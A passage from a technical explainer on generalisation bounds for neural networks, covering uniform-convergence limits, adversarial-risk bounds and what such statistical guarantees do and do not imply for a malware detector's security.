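The number of files required therefore depends on the proof as well as the cover. At scale 0.1, the detector's weight-rounding cover has a metric entropy of 1.58 × 10⁸ nats, so this method requires 570 billion files, whereas the simple derivation required 83 million. These counts are a fair way to compare covers only when the same proof turns each cover into a bound.

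The two researchers made that comparison on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected sigmoid networks on 59,000 images. (A sigmoid unit squashes its weighted sum into an interval of length 1.) The baseline network had three hidden layers of 250 units, and others had two to five hidden layers or widths from 64 to 1,500. From the lowest count to the highest, the covers ranked as follows:

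1. their own cover, for networks with a little random noise added between layers
2. a cover from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook that counts weights and limits how much each layer can stretch its input
3. a cover based on the pseudo-dimension
4. the spectral cover of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky
5. an older norm-based cover, also from the textbook.

For the baseline network, the two best covers needed roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹² examples. Across all the networks, the graphs extend to about 10³³ examples for the first four covers and about 10¹⁴⁷ when the fifth is included. The measured gap between training and test error was less than 0.02.

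Surprisingly, counting the weights gave better results than measuring their norms. For the network of width 1,500, Fathollah Pour reports that the product of norms contributes a factor of about 10⁹ to the spectral cover's metric entropy, and the scale contributes another factor of 4 × 10⁴. In the older norm-based cover, the norms alone contribute 10⁵³. He puts the number of parameters at 5 × 10⁹, but the layout he describes has only about 5.7 million weights, so the norms compare even less favourably with the parameter count.

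Noise helps because it stops later layers from amplifying small differences. If two versions of a layer have nearly the same output, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both gives two nearly identical probability distributions. No later layer can make those distributions easier to tell apart, however large its weights are. The metric entropy grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ, so σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to outperform the other covers. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding noise that small to an output of 0.1 would not change it. The result requires bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

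### A bound of 12% for telling 0 from 1

*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) gives an error bound for a small convolutional network with sigmoid units, trained on 12,665 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. With 95% confidence and a margin of 0.5, the error is at most 12.062%. The test error was 0.095%, so the bound is about 127 times the test error, but it is still well below the 50% error of random guessing.

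The largest part of the bound, 0.081, is the Rademacher complexity of 0.00504 multiplied by 16, the formula's factor for two labels and a margin of 0.5. The confidence level and the choice of margin add 0.033. The remaining 0.007 is the share of training images with a margin of 0.5 or less.

The result depends heavily on the type of network. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and the formula includes this factor once for each of the three layers, which divides the complexity by 64. ReLU has a slope of up to 1, so with the same weights the main term would be 5 or more. The formula also assumes that each filter in the second layer has nine weights, whereas a filter in a standard convolutional layer would read all 32 channels from the previous layer and have 288.

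Truong claims non-vacuous bounds only when the number of labels, M, is small. His main term is proportional to M, but he assumes in the proof that the scores of the wrong labels come in the same order on every example. With two labels, this always holds because there is only one wrong label. With more labels, an older factor that he cites, M(2M − 1), is safer. For ten labels and the same complexity, it would give a main term of 3.8.

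He also puts the network's weights directly into the formula, without the correction needed when limits on the weights are set after training. The 12% is best read, then, as an estimate for an easy task, and would need that correction to become a full guarantee.

### Bounds that rise with more data

Training on more data changes a network's weights, while copying the training set does not. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks on MNIST samples of different sizes and measured how the weights changed. Each network had five layers and a width of 1,024, and was trained on one image at a time until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

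They tracked the distance of the weights from their random starting values and the product of the layers' spectral norms. Both appear in the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and in a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. The table gives the approximate growth rates they found and what each rate implies for ten times as much data.

| Quantity | Growth with n | With ten times the data |
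|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | 2.7 times smaller |
| Distance from the starting weights | n^0.42 | 2.6 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | n | 10 times larger |
| Both bounds, at margin 10 | n^0.68 | 4.8 times larger |
| Both bounds, at the median margin | n^0.48 | 3 times larger |

The bounds divide by √n, but their numerators grew faster than √n. Using the median margin helps a little because that margin also grew with n, but it counts half of the training images as errors.

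Measuring distance from a better reference point would not have solved the problem. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on different samples, the distance between their final weights also grew like n^0.42. Every network on the straight line between the two had about the same test error, so as n grew, the weights differed more in ways that hardly affected accuracy.

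The growth was weaker with larger training batches and stronger in deeper networks. Bounds based on parameter counts don't have this problem, because the count stays the same as n grows.

These experiments date from 2019 and used small networks. The rank-based bound of October 2025 might do better on this test because, with its parameter p close to 0, it would fall like 1/√n if the ranks of the weight matrices stayed the same. But it was vacuous for the malware network, so it fails the first test.

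### A good classifier with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter construct a case in which no measure of the weights can give a bound that falls with n, if the proof uses uniform convergence in both directions. The classifier is linear, and each input has two parts. The first is a short signal that points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The second consists of D independent Gaussian noise values, scaled so that the squared length of this part is about 32.

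Training starts from weights of zero and takes one gradient step for each example. The weights on the signal then point in the right direction and contribute 4 to the margin of every input. The weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the margin on a new input is about 4 ± 1, and the classifier mislabels about one new input in 25,000. The variation is small because the noise in a new input is almost unrelated to the noise in the training set. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise, which adds 32 to the margin and brings it to about 36.

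Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and label the same, changes the noise's contribution to the margin from 32 to −32. The margins fall to about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

Uniform convergence allows us to exclude a fraction δ of unusual samples, but if δ is small, at least one pair of original and reversed samples remains. The classifier trained on the original sample has an error rate near 0 on new data and 1 on the reversed sample, so any two-sided bound that covers both samples must be close to 1.

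*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) emphasises that the uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous even when the class contains only classifiers that training returns, all with negligible test error. The common defence of uniform convergence, dropping the functions that training never returns, therefore doesn't help here. A norm-based bound also fails. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so even with a margin of 36, twice the Rademacher complexity bound is about 1.9 for every n.

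In this example, the classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on new data. This error is harmless to an engineer, who only needs to know that risk is not much higher than empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The simple covering bound limits risk from above, but the same cover and Hoeffding's inequality give an equal limit in the other direction, so its complexity term must also be close to 1 in this example.

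The linear example needs more noise values than training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter prove similar results for a sufficiently wide ReLU network and for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. For the infinitely wide network, the number of inputs only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

### Bounding a simpler classifier first

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier that makes no mistakes and has very few parameters. Uniform convergence works well for this simpler classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on this idea. They call the simpler classifier a surrogate and split the expected generalisation gap of the trained classifier into three parts:

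- the trained classifier's risk minus the surrogate's risk
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the surrogate's empirical risk minus the trained classifier's empirical risk.

Uniform convergence only has to bound the surrogate's gap. In the linear example, the surrogate's gap and the difference in empirical risk are both 0, so only the difference in risk remains, which is about 1 in 25,000. But we calculated that figure from the known distribution of the noise. A malware engineer does not know the distribution of future files and would need another way to bound the difference in risk.

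Negrea and colleagues apply the method to linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the fitted function passes through every training point. Their surrogate is the function the same procedure would fit to noise-free labels. Nobody can compute this function from real data, which lack those labels, but it can still be used in a proof. For an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they construct a surrogate by redrawing part of the training data at random and retraining.

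They agree that uniform convergence fails for the original predictors in both examples, and they prove it for the regression case. The impossibility result therefore stands, but uniform convergence can still be used for part of a proof about the trained classifier. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) similarly concludes that the replies up to that year needed either a surrogate or a restricted problem, and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data were still missing.

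The counterexamples show that a good classifier may have no good uniform-convergence bound, whichever class is chosen. They are artificial, so they don't prove that every bound must fail for a detector trained on real files.

### Does a lower bound mean a better network?

Even a vacuous bound could help an engineer choose between networks. Suppose three networks have test errors of 2%, 3% and 5%, and their bounds are 400, 900 and 700. Ranking the networks by their bounds orders two of the three pairs correctly and reverses only the second and third networks. If the bounds did this well across many designs, the engineer could pick the network with the lowest bound and ignore how large that bound is.

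*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2020) compared measures from the literature with the generalisation gaps of trained networks on a large scale. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, many of the measures were negatively correlated with generalisation. An engineer who used such a measure to choose a network would tend to pick one that generalises worse.

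Nagarajan and Kolter found that processing fewer images at a time during training slightly reduced the test error but raised the bounds by about a factor of 100. Choosing the training settings with the lowest bounds would therefore have given slightly worse networks.

### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every source of data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that no bound can be uniformly tight if it depends only on the hypothesis class, the training set and the function that training returned, so more careful proofs cannot produce one. If a class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of risk from these three inputs must sometimes be wrong by almost 1/8 or more.

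The 1/8 comes from a case with d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The training sample contains at most half of them, and training returns a function with no errors on that sample. The function might be right on every unseen input, for a risk of 0. But if the correct labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to the function, it would get about half of them wrong, for a risk of at least 1/4.

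The training set and the function are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only these gives the same answer in both. Any single estimate of the error is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. An upper bound has to hold in both cases, so it must be at least 1/4 even when the function makes no errors.

Gastpar and colleagues show that the failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source. The five-layer detector probably meets the condition on sample size, because its VC dimension is likely to be more than twice the number of training files, which is 60,000.

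Researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers. Gastpar and colleagues include bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and spectral norms when applied to large networks, but they acknowledge that other readings have merit. A bound can also be tight for one detector without being tight everywhere. Under the theorem, the engineer needs a further assumption about the data or the training algorithm to know that the bound is tight for that detector.

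### What if the bound knows the training algorithm?

Information about the algorithm can help a great deal. If an algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, the function's average error on the sample is an excellent estimate of its risk, but the algorithm learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between learning well and having a bound that is tight for all sources of data.

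The main example uses parity functions, each of which computes whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the training set is small, several of them may fit it perfectly, and an algorithm that learns well must favour some over others.

The algorithm's risk can be 0 if the true function is one it is biased towards, but it is 1/2 if the true function is another that fits the same data. Even a formula that takes the algorithm into account gives the same estimate in both cases, so its estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. For a similar task with 11 labels, two different functions disagree on 10/11 of inputs, and this minimum error rises to about 0.45.

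Gastpar and colleagues suggest that future work should look for bounds that suit specific combinations of algorithm and data source. They also note that their results do not apply to a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. In the parity example, the wrong function would mislabel about half of such a set, and the engineer would see the problem after a few dozen examples.

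## Extending a bound to inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker can alter a malicious file to try to get it past a malware detector. Adversarial risk measures how well the detector withstands such alterations. The engineer first specifies which alterations are permitted, for example all changes of up to 0.1 to each measurement. The adversarial risk is then the expected loss on an example drawn from the data distribution when the attacker makes the permitted alteration that causes the highest loss. The empirical adversarial risk is the average of this highest loss over the n training examples.

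The simple bound applies to adversarial risk because its cover uses the domain infinity norm. The ten-weight classifier's gap of about 0.08 therefore still holds, provided altered inputs stay between 0 and 1. The five-layer detector's complexity term is 37 with or without an attacker. The norm-based bounds for deep networks do not extend to adversarial risk in this way, because they use covers on the training sample.

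### Why a cover on the sample can fail

Suppose the attacker can turn a training file into version A or version B. A detector f has a loss of 0.1 on the original file, 0.2 on A and 0.9 on B. Another detector, g, has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on the same three files. Both have the same loss on the original file, so g can represent f in a cover on the sample. But the attacker can raise the loss of f to 0.9 and that of g only to 0.3.

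The attacker also chooses a different version for each detector, B against f and A against g. The layer-by-layer proof of Bartlett and colleagues then no longer applies, because it needs a fixed list of inputs. The inputs an attacker picks depend on the weights of every layer, including the later ones.

### Adding the alterations to the sample

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, restore a fixed list by putting the altered inputs into the sample. Their argument has three steps:

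1. For each training example, treat a network's loss as a function of the alteration. If the losses of two networks differ by at most ε for every alteration of an example, their worst losses on that example also differ by at most ε.
2. There are usually infinitely many alterations, so cover them too. This requires a Lipschitz condition: for some number τ, changing the alteration by a distance r changes the loss by at most τr, for every network in the class and every example. In a cover of the alterations at scale ε/(2τ), every alteration then has a stand-in that gives nearly the same loss, to within ε/2.
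3. Pair every training example with every alteration in that finite cover. On this enlarged sample, cover the ordinary losses at scale ε/2 in the sample infinity norm.

The two errors of ε/2 add up to ε, so the covering number of the worst losses at scale ε is at most that of the ordinary losses at scale ε/2 on the enlarged sample. The second covering number no longer involves a maximum, so any existing infinity-norm covering bound for a class of networks applies to it. A root-mean-square cover would not be enough, because it can be badly wrong at a few points and the attacker may pick one of them.

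For losses between 0 and 1, the main theorem states that with probability at least 1−δ, every network in the class satisfies

adversarial risk ≤ empirical adversarial risk + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + 8α + (24/√n) ∫_α^1 √(ln N(ε/2)) dε,

where N(ε/2) is the covering number on the enlarged sample and α is whichever positive number gives the smallest total. The n in this formula is still the number of original examples. The altered copies are not independent draws, so they do not count as extra data.

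### What 784 pixels cost

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the cover of the alterations needs a step of 0.02, the cover has ten values per pixel and 10^784 alterations of each image. With 60,000 training images, the enlarged sample has 6 × 10^788 points.

The enlarged sample loosens the bound less than its size suggests, because the infinity-norm counts that Mustafa and colleagues use include the number of points only inside a logarithm, and the bound takes the square root of that logarithm. If the logarithm contained only the number of points, its square root would be about 3.3 for the 60,000 unaltered images and 43 for the enlarged sample, a roughly 13-fold increase. The real increase is somewhat smaller, because the logarithm also contains quantities that the attack does not change.

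The step of 0.02 was an assumption, and a network whose output changes sharply with its input needs a smaller one. For the malware network with five layers of 1,000 units, a margin of 10 and weights of equal size, their formula gives τ ≈ 640. At ε = 0.1, covering changes of up to 0.1 requires 1,280 values for each of the 1,000 measurements. The square root of the logarithm is 85, about 26 times its value without an attacker.

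In general, this factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements the attacker can change. The bound also rises because the changes can make inputs longer. Changing each of 1,000 measurements by 0.1 can add 3.2 to an input of length 10, which raises the bound by another 32%. If the attacker's limit applies to the length of the whole change, this second increase no longer grows with the number of measurements.

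Both effects depend on the kind of attack. Mustafa and colleagues also consider an attacker who rotates or shears an image, which takes only four numbers to describe. With ten values for each number, there are 10,000 alterations per image, and the square root of the logarithm is 4.5 instead of 43. They found no earlier bound for such attacks, because previous work had considered only attackers who add a small change to the input.

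A second bound holds for smooth losses. If the empirical adversarial risk is 0, this bound shrinks like 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√n.

### Earlier bounds and their limits

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of the worst alteration exactly. An attacker who can change each coordinate of an input by up to β can lower the margin by up to β times the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) uses this formula to bound the Rademacher complexity under attack.

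For the ten-weight classifier with 10,000 training files, the bound on the complexity was 0.1, and an attack with β = 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to it. The same attack can lower every margin by 0.5, which can raise the ramp loss on a training file by 0.5 when γ = 1. The attack therefore mainly increases the empirical adversarial risk, which the engineer can measure, and hardly affects the gap.

A deep network has no such formula. Khim and Loh replace the network with a "tree transform", which lets the attacker choose a separate alteration for each path through the network. The transformed network's loss is at least as high as the real network's worst loss. The transformed network is easier to analyse because the maximum over alterations applies only to the first layer, where the linear formula works.

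The tree transform permits impossible attacks. Suppose two hidden units both output the input x, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the score is always 0. If the attacker can change x by 0.1, the transform lets one unit receive x + 0.1 and the other x − 0.1, and the score appears to reach 0.2. The transform allows four separate alterations for two hidden layers of two units each, and 10¹² for the malware network's four hidden layers. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the looseness grows exponentially with depth, so the bound can be vacuous for deep networks.

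Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, also bound linear classifiers directly and use a substitute loss for networks. The substitute is an upper limit on the worst loss, obtained by semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently. This limit was available only for networks with one hidden layer, so their bound for networks covers only that case.

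Gao and Wang later used the loss under one attack, the fast gradient sign method. A bound on that loss does not bound the loss under other attacks, which an attacker is free to use.

### One altered input for two networks

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, compare two networks at a single altered input, which they call an intermediate adversarial example. They take whichever network has the higher worst-case loss and use the alteration that gives that loss. This method avoids both substitute losses and an enlarged sample.

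In the earlier example, f has the higher worst loss, at version B. The worst losses differ by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the losses at B differ by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The difference at B is always at least as large as the difference between worst losses, because g's worst loss is at least its loss at B. So to limit the difference between worst losses, we only need to limit the difference between the two networks at one permitted input.

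That input depends on both networks, so Xiao and colleagues use a cover of the weight matrices, which does not depend on any input. They then follow the error through the layers, much as in the weight-rounding argument. For a network of width W and depth L, inputs of length at most B and alterations of length at most β, the complexity grows like

(B + β) · W · √(L ln L) · (product of the layers' Frobenius norms) / √n.

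This bound includes both the square root of the number of weights and the product of the norms. For the malware network with alterations of length up to 1, the full formula gives about 2.5 billion. Most of this is avoidable. The proof runs Dudley's integral up to the largest possible difference between scores, but the ramp loss never exceeds 1. Stopping the integral at 1 moves the product of norms into a logarithm and reduces the complexity to a few hundred, though the bound is still vacuous.

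### A claim to match the ordinary bound

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues avoids the factor W by using Maurey's sampling argument, which covers a layer's outputs instead of its weights. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this factor when an attacker alters the inputs. They define a uniform cover of a layer as one finite set of weight matrices whose outputs form a cover for every permitted list of inputs. They claim that sampling produces a uniform cover as small as the ordinary one. If so, the attack would affect the bound only by increasing the norm of the inputs.

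Their bound matches the first version of the result by Bartlett and colleagues, which uses the sum of all absolute weights in each layer. The later version uses the (2,1)-norm. The sum can be larger than the (2,1)-norm by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs, though *Bridging the Gap* calls the difference relatively minor. When all the malware network's weights have the same size, the sum is 20,000 per layer and the (2,1)-norm is 632. With alterations of length up to 1, the term before constants and logarithms is then about 16,000, compared with 460 for the later version without an attacker.

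One step of the proof is also doubtful. Suppose a score adds up 1,000 coordinates of the input, each with weight 0.001, and sampling replaces it with the average of 100 of those coordinates. For any fixed list of inputs, some such average is accurate, but a different list may need a different average. The definition of a uniform cover allows this. However, the proof compares the network with its approximation at an intermediate adversarial example that depends on the approximation chosen, so the approximation may not be accurate there.

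Changing each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.1 can open a gap of 0.18 between the score and its stand-in, so the choice of stand-in matters. The proof does not show that any stand-in is accurate at the altered inputs it leads to. Without that step, the claim that the bound matches the ordinary one is unproven.

### Measured gaps under attack

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 convolutional networks from the VGG family on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. They trained some in the ordinary way and the others with adversarial training, which alters each training image to raise the loss before the network learns from it. Their attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255, using 20 steps to search for a harmful change during training and 40 during testing. The table shows the errors of the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10.

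| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The network with ordinary training has no generalisation gap under attack because it misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets. Adversarial training removes almost all errors on the attacked training images, but the network still misclassifies most attacked test images.

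Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gaps partly to the weights. The product of Frobenius norms divided by the margin was consistently larger after adversarial training. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, reduced the norms and the gap but worsened the networks' fit to the training data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network needs large weights to fit attacked images, and say testing this would take much larger experiments.

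The experiments show that larger norms go together with larger gaps, but adversarial training changes more than the norms, so the norms may not cause the larger gaps. The bounds are too loose to show whether they do. Xiao and colleagues treat each gap as proportional to its bound, but the bounds exceed 10⁹ even on CIFAR-10, while no gap can exceed 1.

### Robustness can need more data

Part of the gap may come from the learning problem itself. Schmidt and colleagues argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning to withstand attacks can take more examples than ordinary learning. They study linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian distributions, one for each label.

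We can calculate how large the difference can be in this setting. Suppose each file has 10,000 measurements, which average +1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. To train a linear classifier, we reverse the signs of the harmless examples and use the average of all the examples as the weights.

A single training example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 0.01%. The margin on a new file averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.5 can therefore lower the margin by half that sum, about 20,300, which is enough to cause an error on almost every file.

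Averaging more examples cancels more of the noise in the weights. With 15 examples, the absolute weights add up to about 13,200, so the attack lowers the margin by about 6,600 and leaves about 3,400. The noise in a new file now has a standard deviation of about 800, so the error under attack is below 0.01%.

The difference grows with the number of measurements. With 100 million measurements and noise of standard deviation 50, one example still gives an ordinary error below 0.01%, but the classifier needs about 480 examples to withstand the attack on half of new files, compared with about five in the smaller problem. These figures apply to training by averaging, and another method might need fewer examples.

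### When uniform convergence of the worst loss fails

All the bounds above are uniform convergence results for the worst loss, and for some classes no such result is possible. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) state their main finding in the title *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. A VC class has finite VC dimension, and an improper learning method may return a function from outside the class.

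Uniform convergence for the worst loss must fail for any class where every proper method fails. If it held, an engineer could pick the function in the class with the lowest empirical adversarial risk. This method is proper, and it would succeed given enough data.

A small example shows how an attacker can cause this. Take 20 harmless files, each with many permitted altered versions, and a class with one function for each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of the files. Each function wrongly flags one altered version of each of its ten files and labels everything else harmless. No two functions flag the same version, so the class cannot label any two inputs in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. Every function is correct on all the unaltered files.

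Now suppose the source produces only ten of the 20 files, all equally often, and the engineer has seen five of them. One function in the class has an adversarial risk of 0, because its ten files are those the source never produces. The engineer can rule out every function that flags a version of a file already seen. Each remaining function flags versions of ten of the 15 unseen files, and the source produces five of those 15. A remaining function chosen at random therefore fails under attack on a third of the source's files on average, although its empirical adversarial risk is 0.

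The same calculation with 2,000 files gives the same average after the engineer has seen 500. But the function that labels every version harmless makes no mistakes. It is outside the class, so only an improper method can return it.

For such a class, a vacuous bound on the worst loss does not mean that robust learning is impossible. Montasser and colleagues also give a bound on adversarial generalisation, but Xiao and colleagues note that it comes with no method for computing it, so an engineer can't apply it to a particular network.

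### What a bound on adversarial risk covers

Suppose a bound limits a detector's adversarial risk to 0.10 for changes of up to 0.05 to each measurement. Then for at least 90% of files from the source, no change within those limits makes the detector mislabel the file. The bound does not cover a change of 0.06 to a single measurement, or any other change outside those limits.

Calculating such a bound requires the true worst loss on each training file. Running an attack gives only a lower limit on that loss, because the search may miss a more harmful change. The 0.02% training error under attack in the VGG experiment is therefore an estimate of the empirical adversarial risk, and a bound calculated from it would not be a guarantee.

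Like ordinary risk, adversarial risk is an average over files from the source, so it can be low even if every file of a rare kind has an altered version that gets past the detector. The bound also does not identify which files have no such version, which would take a separate certificate for each file.

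## Judging whether a statistical guarantee supports a security claim

Suppose an engineer obtains a bound tight enough to prove, with 95% confidence, that a malware detector mislabels at most one in 1,000 new files from the same source. A security team wants to know whether anyone can get a malicious file past the detector, which this bound does not establish.

### One failure is enough

If the true error is exactly 0.1% and an attacker draws 5,000 files at random from the source, the chance that the detector labels all of them correctly is 0.999^5,000, or 0.7%, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error. If that error is a malicious file labelled harmless, the attacker can keep sending the same file until the engineer changes the detector.

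The table shows how low the error rate must be to withstand even this unskilled attacker. The last column gives the number of training files needed for the last term of the simple bound to fall to that rate, for a class with only one function and δ = 0.05.

| Error rate | Chance of a failure in 5,000 draws | Training files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 39% | 150 million |
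| 0.001% | 4.9% | 15 billion |
| 0.0001% | 0.5% | 1.5 trillion |

If a single fixed detector makes no mistakes on the sample, a sharper calculation lowers the requirement in the last row to about 3 million files. Accounting for a deep network's metric entropy would raise all of these figures.

The rate of missed malware can also be much higher than the overall error. If 1% of files are malicious and every error is a missed malicious file, an overall error of 0.1% means the detector misses 10% of malicious files. An attacker who tries seven malicious files from the source then has a better than even chance of getting at least one past the detector. The engineer could bound the miss rate directly by counting only malicious files, but 60,000 training files would include only about 600 of them, which would make the last term of the bound ten times larger.

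A skilled attacker starts from a particular file they want to get through and searches for a way past the classifier, whereas random draws only turn up files the classifier happens to get wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

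An attacker's search can succeed even when failures are rare, because they may lie close to almost every input. Suppose a file has 1,000 independent measurements, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector fails whenever their sum exceeds 97.7. The sum has a standard deviation of about 31.6, so the detector fails on 0.1% of files. But half of all files have a sum above 0, and raising every measurement by 0.098 makes the detector fail on all of these. Raising every measurement by 0.171 makes it fail on 99% of all files, so a detector with an error of 0.1% can have an adversarial risk of 99%.

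### Small average error, large error at one input

More data may not remove such failures, even if the average error converges to zero. Suppose a network trained on n examples equals the true function except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 1/n, which three ReLU units can produce. The network's mean squared error on uniformly drawn inputs is 1/(3n), or about 0.000006 for 60,000 examples, but its largest error is 1 for every n.

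A guarantee in the domain infinity norm would exclude the spike. If a detector's score is within 0.01 of the correct score on every possible input, an attacker can exploit only inputs whose correct score is within 0.01 of the decision threshold. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) studies when a trained network can achieve this kind of accuracy in regression, where the training outputs are values of an unknown function plus random noise.

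Statisticians had already proved convergence in the domain infinity norm for many older methods, which add up fixed basis functions with adjustable weights. Deep networks don't have that form, and the usual results for networks trained by least squares concern only mean squared error. Imaizumi notes that earlier work had not proved convergence in the domain infinity norm for such networks.

Ordinary adversarial training does not solve the problem. It trains the network to match each training output at every input within a distance h of the training input. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, the data has no noise, and h is 0.5. The true function has a worst-case squared loss of 0.25 on every example, because altering the input can move its output by 0.5 while the target stays the same. The constant function 0.5 has an average loss of only 0.083, so training favours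 it over the true function. More data does not help, because any function close to the true one everywhere also has a loss near 0.25.

Imaizumi proves that this can make training inconsistent. For some choice of true function, noise, source and h, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for every n ≥ 3. (The sentence after the proposition is evidently missing the word "not", so it reads as a claim of convergence.) The failure occurs because the correct output of a regression changes with the input, so the result does not carry over directly to malware labels, which stay the same when an attacker disguises a file.

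The proposed correction changes the training target when the input is altered. A simpler method, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest training examples, first estimates the output at every altered input. The network then learns to match those estimates under the worst alteration. The simpler method must converge in the infinity norm over the input domain.

The proof works because an error at one input affects the worst-case loss of every training example within h of it. If inputs have d dimensions and the source's density is above some minimum throughout the input space, the probability of drawing such an example is at least a constant times h^d. A large error anywhere therefore raises the average worst-case loss by a predictable amount.

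That assumption about density is hard to defend in security, because an attacker can build files with many combinations of measurements that never occur in ordinary files. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest possible training loss, and training in practice may not find that network.

### Consistency promises no rate

Imaizumi's first result about the corrected method is a consistency theorem. If the true function is continuous, the expected squared error in the domain infinity norm tends to zero as the network grows with n, but the theorem does not give a convergence rate.

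Proving that a method is consistent does not bound its error at a given sample size. Suppose one method's error is 1/√n and another's is 1/ln n, where n is the number of examples. Both are consistent, but with 60,000 examples the first has an error of 0.4% and the second 9%. The second would need about 10^43 examples to reach 1%. A method that guessed at random until n reached a trillion and made no mistakes afterwards would also be consistent. Consistency results for classifiers that estimate information leakage have the same limitation.

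To obtain a rate, Imaizumi assumes that the true function is smooth, with a smoothness index β. The squared error then shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. For β = 1 and ten inputs, halving the largest error takes about 4,000 times as much data. For 1,000 inputs, it takes more than 10^300 times as much. No method can have a better rate for all functions of this smoothness, so a better training procedure would not remove this data requirement.

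A rate is not enough to judge the current detector, because it leaves out the constant. The bound behind this rate contains a factor of h^(−d), which Imaizumi treats as a constant because it does not depend on n. With alterations of up to h = 0.1 and d = 1,000 measurements, that factor is 10^1,000. A finite-sample bound with explicit constants gives the engineer a number to check, though the number is usually vacuous.

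### The attacker can change the source

All these results assume that new files come from the same distribution as the training files. Suppose one malware family makes up 0.05% of files and always gets past the detector, which an error bound of 0.1% allows. If attackers notice and send that family until it makes up 5% of files, the error rises to at least 5%, although the detector has not changed.

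Some bounds allow for changes in how common each kind of file is. If no kind of file becomes more than K times as common as before, the new risk is at most K times the old one. With K = 10, a risk of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%. With K = 1,000, the limit is 100%, so the bound is vacuous. No finite K exists if attackers introduce a kind of malware that never appeared in the original source. The engineer therefore has to predict how much attackers will change the source, and a more cautious prediction gives a weaker guarantee.

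Game-theoretic bounds make no assumption about the source. They let an opponent choose each file knowing all earlier predictions. For each file, the engineer randomly picks a function from a cover of size N, favouring functions with low losses so far, and then learns the true label. A standard result limits the engineer's expected average loss over T files to the average loss of the best function in the cover plus √(ln N/(2T)). For the ten-weight classifier and 10,000 files, the second term is 0.059, almost the same as the last term of the simple bound.

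The guarantee is relative to the best single function in the cover on the files the opponent chose. If every function in the cover misclassifies those files, the guarantee can hold even though the engineer misclassifies them too. It also requires the engineer to learn the correct label after every prediction, but a missed malware file may stay undiscovered for months.

### The attacker can change the training set

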